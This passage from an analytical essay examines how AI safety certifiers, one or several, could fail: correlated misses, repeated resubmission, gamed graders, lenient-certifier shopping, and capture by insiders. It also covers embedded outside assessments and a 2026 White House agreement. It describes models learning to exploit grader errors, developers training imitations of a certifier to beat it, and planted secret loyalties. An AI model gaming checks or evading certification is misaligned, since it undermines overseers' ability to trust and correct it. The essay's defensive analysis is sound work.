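| Most likely result | Roughly 7 to 13 pass | None pass |
| Chance that none pass | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 pass | Practically zero | 1% |

A real certifier would be somewhere between these extremes, with some scattered misses and some shared ones. If n unsafe candidates apply, the certifier misses a share a of them, and c is the correlation between its misses on any two candidates, then the standard deviation of the number that pass is

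√(na(1 − a)(1 + (n − 1)c)).

With 1,000 candidates and a miss rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the number that pass is about 3 when c, the correlation between misses, is 0, about 32 when c is 0.1 and about 99 when c is 1. Even a weak tendency to miss the same things makes the outcome much less predictable, and adding more candidates doesn't solve this. With 100,000 candidates, the number that pass would usually be within a few percent of the average if misses were independent, but the standard deviation would still be about three times the average if c were 0.1. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, similarly predicts that correlated risk persists as the number of agents grows and matters most in extreme cases, though its experiments have not yet tested the effect of increasing that number.

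Even if shared and separate checks lead to the same average number of failures, the shared check causes more expected damage if damage grows faster than the number of failures. When ten shops' agents fail, customers can go elsewhere and engineers can repair the agents, but when 1,000 fail together, there may be too few alternatives and engineers. If damage grew with the square of the number of failures, the expected damage would be about 110 units with separate checks and 10,000 with the shared one.

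Years without a failure would also be misleading. If each year's candidates brought a new 1% chance of a complete miss, the certifier would have an 82% chance of a spotless record after twenty years (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Separate checks would have let through about 200 unsafe systems by then, and people would have learned from the accidents. With the single certifier, they might have cut the budget for human audits because the audits never found anything.

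*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) uses the term "single-model systemic risk" for failures that spread because many services depend on the same model. A sole certifier would create this risk even if the AI systems it certified were all built differently, because they would all have passed the same check.

### Training until something passes

So far each candidate has had one attempt, but developers can change a rejected system and resubmit it. Suppose a company has 200 unsafe versions of an agent, saved at different points in training, and the certifier has an independent 1% chance of passing each. The chance that at least one passes is

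1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A company that resubmits an unsafe system until it passes may sincerely believe that it finally fixed the problem. If the certifier has a 1% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system on each submission, a limit of five submissions would reduce the company's chance of getting one through to about 5%. But if 200 companies each submitted one unsafe system once, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one would pass.

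Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a similar problem in programming, where a model can keep writing solutions until one passes a set of tests. More attempts produce more passes but can't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because the harm from wrong solutions outweighed the benefit of right ones in further attempts.

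The same arithmetic applies to certificates. Suppose the certifier passes 1% of unsafe versions and 95% of safe ones. A careful developer, with 5% unsafe versions, and a careless one, with 95%, both resubmit until they succeed. The careless developer needs about 18 attempts on average. The chance that its certified system is unsafe is then

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17,

compared with about 0.0006 for the careful developer. Both hold the same certificate, but one system is about 300 times as likely to be unsafe. A certificate that stated the number of attempts would help buyers tell them apart.

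Independent misses are less harmful, because nobody can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic using an automatic grader with deliberate errors. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. When the grader consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, some models stopped improving too early, and others learned to produce that kind of answer and almost stopped solving the problems. This could happen even when the grader made very few such errors at the start. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and likewise concluded that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate.

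Graders with consistent errors are common. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official graders of six sets of tasks for AI agents by running solutions against them. In two of the sets, one of which had the most carefully written graders in the audit, about a third of the tasks had a grader with a confirmed defect. Most of the defects made the graders too lenient.

A certifier would be harder to exploit than these graders in one respect, because it would give feedback less often. A model in training gets a mark for each of thousands of answers, while a developer might get one verdict every few weeks. But a developer could train a model to imitate the certifier and practise against the imitation without limit. The public log of verdicts that would help outsiders detect favouritism would also provide training data for the imitation. If someone stole the certifier's weights,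 developers could practise against the certifier itself.

It is less clear that a single examiner attracts more gaming than several would. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note that if all employers use the same hiring algorithm, a trick that improves an applicant's score works on all of them rather than just one. But they point out that an applicant facing many algorithms might still do best by gaming one of them. This point is even stronger for safety certificates if a developer needs only one approval, because the developer can look for the weakest examiner.

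The authority could keep its tests secret and change them often. Secrecy would make it harder to train for the test, but also harder for a rejected developer to show that the test was unfair.

### When the certifier stops working

A certifier can also fail by giving no verdict. If it judges only new versions, an outage leaves Marlow 2.1 running but delays Marlow 2.2. The delay is a nuisance if 2.2 only improves the tone of voice, but it is dangerous if 2.2 fixes a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting. If the certifier also approves individual actions, an outage stops all refunds as well.

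If the certifier returns no verdict, the authority must either let systems go ahead or block them, the same choice a browser faces when it can't check whether a certificate has been revoked. Letting them go ahead would give attackers a reason to disable the certifier, while blocking them would mean that a fault in the certifier stops every system that needs its approval. In November 2025, many websites that depend on Cloudflare returned errors although nothing was wrong with the websites themselves. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages, reports that requests failed when Cloudflare's system for managing bots tried to evaluate them.

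The outage of 19 July 2024 is a closer precedent, because an automatic check approved the update that caused it. The update, to security software made by CrowdStrike, crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it contained a rule that compared 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the 21st, which was past the end of the list.

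CrowdStrike used a program called the Content Validator to check such updates before release. The validator also assumed that there would be 21 values, so it approved the file. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so the software never read it. Each version of the software had also passed Microsoft's certification tests, but only with the update files that existed at the time. The file that caused the crash came later and counted as configuration data, so it needed no new certificate. This is the configuration drift that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

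CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. Afterwards it began sending such updates to small groups of computers first and gave customers more control over when to install them. About 99% of the affected product's usual Windows installations were back online after ten days.

An authority could introduce changes to its certifier in the same way. For a month, the new version could judge a small share of candidates alongside the old one, and people could examine every disagreement. But staging works best for failures that people notice immediately, such as a crashed computer. A certifier that has started to pass unsafe systems keeps issuing certificates that look normal. CrowdStrike's failure also spared computers that ran a competitor's product, whereas all other AI systems would depend on the sole certifier.

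### Whether to withdraw every certificate

If people discovered that the certifier had been missing a whole class of flaws for two years, they would have to decide, as browser makers did with Symantec, whether to withdraw every certificate at once.

European medicines regulators dealt with a similar case more recently. Synapse Labs, a company in Pune, India, tested whether generic medicines release the same amount of active substance in the body as the originals. After an inspection found irregularities in its data, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had to decide what to do about more than 400 medicines, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*. There was no evidence that any of them was harmful or ineffective.

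The agency let a medicine stay on the market if other data supported it, and recommended suspending the rest until their makers supplied new data. According to EMA's *Synapse* page, national authorities could postpone the suspension of medicines that their country could not easily replace for up to two years, provided that the companies submitted new data within one. The review began in July 2023 and led to a binding decision in May 2024.

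This is a sensible model for AI certificates, but it works only if someone else can supply the missing data. Makers of generic medicines could hire another laboratory. If the only AI certifier is under suspicion, developers would need human auditors, who could not re-examine thousands of systems quickly or cheaply.

The authority would therefore have to choose which systems to keep running in the meantime. Suppose 1% of the certified systems are unsafe. Let B be the benefit of running a safe system until its new audit, and H the harm from running an unsafe one. Keeping a system is worthwhile on average if

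0.99B > 0.01H, or H < 99B.

An agent such as Marlow, with refunds capped at €50, would probably meet this condition. An agent that orders materials for a biology laboratory might not, even though it is no more likely to be unsafe. Withdrawing every certificate would shut down 99 safe systems for each unsafe one, but keeping them all would ignore the risk from the few systems that could do irreparable damage. The calculation also treats failures as independent. If one flaw could make thousands of systems fail together, the authority should be stricter than the formula implies. Announcing the flaw could also increase H by telling attackers what to look for.

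### Raters paid by the firms they rated

An authority might also be tempted not to look for such a flaw, or not to act on it. Credit rating agencies did this before the 2008 financial crisis. These companies grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA the highest grade. American regulators used the grades, for example to determine how much capital a bank had to hold. Banks were selling securities backed by large pools of home loans, which few buyers could analyse, so buyers relied heavily on the agencies.

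*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) summarised a US Senate investigation of the two largest credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). The banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies. Between 2002 and 2007, the revenues of the three leading agencies doubled to more than $6 billion a year, mostly because of complex products like these. Bankers argued with analysts about ratings and sometimes pushed to have difficult analysts removed. One S&P analyst complained in an email of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share."

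HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes a statement that Moody's gave 9,029 mortgage securities a AAA rating in 2006, more than 30 each working day. They were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. According to Levin, 93% of the securities rated AAA in 2006 and backed by subprime loans, which went to riskier borrowers, had fallen to "junk" status by 2010. AAA investments had historically had an expected loss below 0.05%.

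The ratings failed together because they relied on a shared assumption. The agencies had little data on how the newer, riskier loans would perform, and their models underestimated the losses. When house prices stopped rising, borrowers across the country could no longer refinance, and thousands of apparently separate ratings turned out to be wrong. A certifier that judged a new kind of AI system by its experience with older ones could make the same mistake.

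The agencies also knew that their models needed improvement. In July 2006, S&P introduced a model that projected much higher default rates for risky loans, but used it only for new securities. Moody's made the same choice. Retesting the old securities would probably have led to downgrades and angered customers. A year later, the two agencies downgraded hundreds of securities within days of each other, and the market for them immediately collapsed. Levin considers the downgrades the most likely immediate trigger of the crisis.

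In his statement, which opened a hearing, he makes only the case against the rating agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to investigate the crisis, blames the collapse of the housing bubble and faults lenders, banks and regulators too. But it agrees that the crisis could not have happened without the agencies, and that investors often relied on them blindly or because rules required it.

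If the certifier's operator depended on developers' fees, it would have a similar conflict of interest, though a sole certifier would have no market share to lose. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict further by funding the operator through a fixed charge on all developers, regardless of the verdicts. They could also require the operator to retest existing systems whenever the certifier changes. S&P later adopted such a rule, with a deadline of one year.

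### Who decides which AI may exist

Independent funding would not make the certifier neutral. If its verdicts are binding, whoever controls the certifier decides which AI systems other people may use. Several groups could each have some of that control.

| Power | Possible abuse |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | A government classes criticism of its policies as harmful output |
| Training the certifier | An insider gives it a secret loyalty |
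| Running it | The operator puts a rival's application at the back of the queue |
| Holding the signing key | Someone issues a certificate without any test |

Any of these abuses could happen without anyone corrupting the whole system. An AI company that helped run the certifier could gain a great deal by delaying one competitor for three months, and could blame the delay on a need for further tests.

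Unfair rejections would be especially hard to detect because a rejected system never runs, so it can't build a safety record that would show the certifier was wrong. Mistaken approvals are easier to detect, since an unsafe system may eventually cause an accident that people can investigate. After ten years of unfair rejections, people might credit the certifier with preventing accidents that would never have happened.

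Hedden and Raghavan are less worried about this kind of exclusion in hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90. But they accept that this argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. If each employer instead hired everyone above a fixed score, an applicant would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one. Certification is like the second case, because the number of certificates isn't fixed. A safe system that a sole certifier wrongly rejects has nowhere else to apply. With several certifiers, a rejected system could apply to another, whether it was safe or unsafe.

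### What a single standard would be good for

The strongest argument for a single certifier comes from the same financial crisis. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US government let financial firms choose among regulators, which led to "a race to the weakest supervisor." If AI developers could choose among certifiers, they would have the same incentive to find the most lenient one, and certifiers would have a reason to be lenient. A single certifier would prevent that race within a country, although developers could still move abroad.

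A single certifier could also make mistakes easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm produces every outcome than when many algorithms interact. Researchers could concentrate on one certifier, and a repair would improve every later verdict. People would also know whom to blame, whereas when a dozen organisations each check part of a system, each can say that the flaw was somebody else's responsibility.

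But an obvious culprit is of little use if nobody can hold it to account. Levin describes a hedge fund that sued over a security that collapsed soon after Moody's and S&P had given its safest parts AAA ratings. The case against the two agencies was dropped because the law did not allow private lawsuits against them, even for reckless ratings. A law that made an AI certifier's verdicts binding would have to specify who pays when it passes an unsafe system, and where a developer can appeal when it rejects a safe one.

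Lawmakers could also divide the powers in the table. A legislature could set the standard in public, one organisation could train the certifier and another could run it. Five others could each hold part of the signing key, and a certificate would be valid only if at least three of them agreed. A court with its own experts could hear appeals and order people to test a rejected system again. This would make the certifier slower and more expensive, but much harder for one group to capture. It would not fix an unintentional blind spot in the certifier, because all five key holders would be signing verdicts from the same model.

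## Would several certifiers do better than one?

A government could appoint several certifiers and combine their verdicts to catch flaws that one certifier can't detect. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the verdicts, how often the certifiers miss the same flaws, and who chooses which certifier examines a system.

### Counting three verdicts

Suppose three certifiers each miss 10% of unsafe systems and reject 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If a system needs all three approvals, an unsafe one passes only if all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. But a safe system fails if any of the three rejects it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

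If two approvals out of three are enough, an unsafe system passes when two or three certifiers miss the danger:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The same calculation for false alarms gives about 0.7%. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 candidates, 100 of them unsafe.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Unsafe systems passed | Safe systems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier decides | 10% | 5% | 10 | 495 |
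| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.1 | 1,412 |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2.8 | 72 |
| One approval of three is enough | 27.1% | 0.01% | 27 | 1 |

A majority vote of three certifiers approves fewer unsafe systems and rejects fewer safe ones than a single certifier. Requiring all three to approve stops about 2.7 more unsafe systems than a majority vote, but rejects 1,340 more safe ones, or roughly 500 for each additional unsafe system stopped. That may be acceptable for an agent that orders materials for a biology laboratory, but hardly for Marlow, so an authority could use different rules for different uses.

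Counting every verdict equally also makes little sense. If one certifier finds a message that makes Marlow reveal another customer's address, the other two can send Marlow the same message. If Marlow reveals the address again, their approvals no longer matter. An authority could therefore let a single reproducible failure block a system, and have human examiners review objections that don't come with one. This would keep much of the benefit of unanimity with fewer false alarms.

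### When certifiers share misses

None of these rules helps with a flaw that every certifier misses. Suppose the certifiers share 30% of their misses. Each still misses 10% of unsafe systems, but 3% are systems that all certifiers miss, however many there are. Among the other 97%, each certifier independently misses about 7.2% (0.07/0.97). If n certifiers must all approve, the share of unsafe systems that pass is

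0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072ⁿ.

| Certifiers that must all approve | Misses if independent | Misses if 30% are shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% | 22.6% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 3.00% | 40.1% |

The second certifier helps a great deal and the third only slightly. After that, extra certifiers do almost nothing except reject more safe systems. An overlap of 30% is not a pessimistic assumption, because it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between two certifiers' misses, lower than the averages of 0.39 and 0.56 that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured between models on other tasks.

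Adding a less accurate certifier can help more than adding a more accurate one if its mistakes differ from those of the existing certifiers. Suppose the first two certifiers together let through 3.5% of unsafe systems, and adding a third that resembles them would lower this to 3.04%. Adding instead a cruder check that misses 30% of unsafe systems, but independently of the first two, would lower it to about 1.05%.

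### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers long debated this problem in the context of *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in a study published in 1986. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million test inputs.

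Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Voting still helped. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while a majority vote among three programs failed about 37 times, averaged over all possible trios. If the programs had failed independently, the majority vote would have failed about once.

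Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed the method properly. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that voting was useless. Their numbers support both points. A fall from 700 failures to 37 is a good reason to use several versions, but anyone who had calculated the risk by multiplying the individual failure rates would have underestimated it by a factor of more than thirty.

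Better separation between the teams might not have prevented the programs from failing together. Some did so because their programmers had made the same mistake, but others had unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The experiment also couldn't reveal errors in the specification, since every program followed it. Certifiers that apply the same official standard would likewise share any gap in it.

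### What would make certifiers different?

Using certifiers from different developers is the easiest precaution. It protects well against a secret loyalty that an insider plants at one company, but much less well against honest mistakes, because models from different companies often fail on the same questions.

Training data is harder to vary, since most developers start from much the same internet text. The examples that teach a certifier to recognize an unsafe system could differ more. One certifier might learn from reports of real accidents and another from models with planted flaws. None of them should learn from another's verdicts, or their judgments would gradually become more alike.

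Differences in method probably matter more. One certifier could question Marlow, another could examine its weights, and an ordinary program could run its refund code on thousands of orders. Testing the code might reveal a flaw that questioning Marlow would miss.

The certifiers also need different sources of evidence. If all three read training logs that the developer supplied, they could all be wrong because of one falsified log. One certifier could instead get records of computing use from the cloud company, or talk to Marlow through ordinary customer accounts.

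An authority could check whether any of this has worked by testing the certifiers on systems with known flaws. A certifier with a mediocre overall score might be worth keeping if it regularly caught flaws the others missed.

Using several different certifiers takes more work, because people have to vet each one separately. It also adds a security risk. If three certifiers need full access to a model's weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 3%.

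### Guards and layers

Another approach, used by engineers who build railway signals and aircraft controls, is to put simpler safeguards around a component they don't fully trust. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They contrast it with efforts to make the AI itself reliable through training and testing, which they call the "trustworthiness" perspective.

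Their main reason is that tests alone can't justify very high confidence. Critical systems may have to fail less than once in a billion uses. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident of that. For conventional systems, engineers get the remaining confidence from understanding the design almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI at present, and they regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI, such as Dalrymple's, as speculative.

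They recommend *guards* that check what the AI does while it is running. The €50 limit on Marlow's refunds is one example. If Marlow attempted a wrong refund once in 1,000 orders, and a guard independently missed one wrong refund in 1,000, a wrong payment would go out about once in a million orders. The guard can be a short program that engineers check completely.

Many guards can't be that simple. A guard that recognises other vehicles for a self-driving car usually needs AI, and so does one that looks for misleading messages to customers. Bloomfield and Rushby would guard each AI guard with a simpler or different component, and repeat this until the last guard is conventional software. For Marlow, the last guard might cut the agent's connection after a set number of refunds in an hour. It couldn't detect dishonesty, but it would limit the damage when the more complex guards failed.

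Layers like these reduce how much depends on the certifier, whether there is one or several. A mistaken approval would cause serious harm only if the guards also failed. But the layers need different weaknesses. If one AI model wrote both Marlow's refund code and its guard, both might mishandle the same voucher.

More layers can also create new problems. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified. Two guards might both fail to check voucher payments because the designers of each thought the other handled them. Planning to recover after a failure works for a faulty train that can stop safely while engineers repair it, but not when the harm is irreversible.

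### Spreading one audit among many auditors

Another way to avoid relying on one certifier is to divide each audit among many participants. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an AI system's written reasoning rather than to decisions about release. It splits the reasoning into segments and sends them to ordinary programs, language models and human experts, who vote on whether each segment is sound. No auditor needs the complete text, which makes it harder to steal the developer's methods.

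One of its examples shows why reasoning is worth auditing. Two medical models calculate a patient's stroke risk, and both reach the right score, 2. But one confuses the patient's age with other numbers, skips a rule, and guesses at high blood pressure from a kidney test. A check of the final answer would pass both models, although the one with the faulty reasoning would probably get the score wrong for a slightly different patient.

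In Huang and colleagues' scheme, auditors stake money, which they can lose if they judge badly, and their votes are weighted by the size of their stakes. Huang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that honest auditors profit, dishonest ones lose money, and the result stays correct even if 30% of participants are malicious. In their experiments, the system was 72.4% accurate, 4 to 18% above the alternatives they tried.

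That is far from accurate enough for a binding verdict. The protection against malicious auditors also doesn't extend to honest auditors who mostly make the same mistake. Financial penalties work best when errors are discovered quickly, but people may not find out for years that an auditor wrongly approved a whole AI system, and by then the auditor may have withdrawn the money.

### Shopping for the most lenient certifier

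So far we have assumed that the authority chooses the certifiers. If developers choose, and need only one approval, several certifiers can be worse than one. With three independent certifiers that each miss 10% of unsafe systems, a developer that tries them in turn has a 27% chance of getting an unsafe system approved. With ten, the chance is 65%. If the three certifiers share 30% of their misses, the chance falls a little, from 27% to about 23%, because a developer gains less from a second opinion that resembles the first.

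If developers can choose among several certifiers, they can seek out the weakest. Suppose nine certifiers each miss 10% of unsafe systems and a tenth misses 40%. Careless developers will learn to apply to the tenth. Assigning certifiers by lottery, and barring second applications, would lower the miss rate for these developers from 40% to an average of 13%.

Competition might not drive lenient certifiers out of business. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have too little reason to invest in safety because buyers can't tell a trustworthy system from an imitation. They compare this to a used-car market in which nobody can identify the bad cars, so good cars don't sell for more. They propose independent certification based on how systems perform in real use.

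But the same problem can affect the certificates. If buyers can't tell a strict certificate from a lenient one, the strict certifier requires more time and work from developers for a certificate that looks identical. Even professional investors may not notice the difference. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, only 14% of whom rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

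The White House's recent agreement with AI companies leaves room for this kind of shopping. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the agreement calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and outside review of the assessors' work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would probably benefit from such rules, but the agreement does lack these definitions.

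Lawmakers could prevent much of the shopping for lenient certifiers by having the authority assign certifiers to developers and pay them from a common fund. Public logs that included rejections would also help.

### Human assessors in late 2026

People can add a kind of variety that another language model can't. They can interview employees, notice that a manager avoids a question, and ask for a document nobody mentioned. Two leading companies have recently let outside assessors work within their organizations.

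In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR's first large report under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that might help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, so readers know it is missing, but they still have to take the conclusions partly on trust.

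OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have separate tasks, so they are closer to a set of different checks than to a panel voting on one question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

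The arrangement soon led to a dispute over access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White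 House agreement, but not Altman's pledge.

That agreement dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its text, which sets out four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
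2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended."
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

This resembles the layered defence that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but every layer except the outside auditor belongs to the company. The auditor's task is also narrower than a certifier's, because it checks whether the controls operate as intended, and they can do so even when the model is one that nobody should release.

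The agreement creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it morally binding. He said the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

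Illinois has gone further with a state law, signed in July 2026, that will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer may release several models between audits, so an annual audit is not equivalent to certifying each system.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the results that regulators have to achieve, and could withdraw the licence of any that failed. Regulators could compete to invent better tests, and some might use AI certifiers. But companies would choose their own regulator and could choose a lenient one, so the plan works only if the government can detect leniency before it leads to an accident.

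### Who can overrule whom?

Under the White House agreement, an outside auditor can tell the board committee that a company's controls don't work, but the text gives the auditor no power to stop a release. The embedded assessors can criticise a company in public, within agreed limits on what they publish, but they can't forbid it to deploy a model either, so the final decision remains with the company.

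If several AI certifiers had binding authority, lawmakers would need to decide more carefully how to divide it among them. One workable division would make it easier to stop a system than to approve it.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a system | Any certifier that demonstrates a reproducible failure | Human examiners, if the failure doesn't recur |
| Approve a system | The certifiers together, with no unresolved objection | The safety authority, at any time |
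| Settle an objection without a demonstration | Human examiners | A court, which can order a new examination |
| Suspend a certificate | The safety authority | A court |
| Dismiss a certifier | The safety authority | A court |

In this scheme, no certifier could overrule a person, and nobody could approve a system alone. Unfair rejections would still be possible, so the examiners would need a deadline for deciding whether a failure was real.

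The human examiners' power would mean little if they saw only what the certifiers or the developer chose to show them. An examiner who has an afternoon to read three AI-written summaries will almost always agree with the majority. Examiners would need their own right to open the records, run the system and question the people who built it. Apollo and OpenAI are now arguing about this access.
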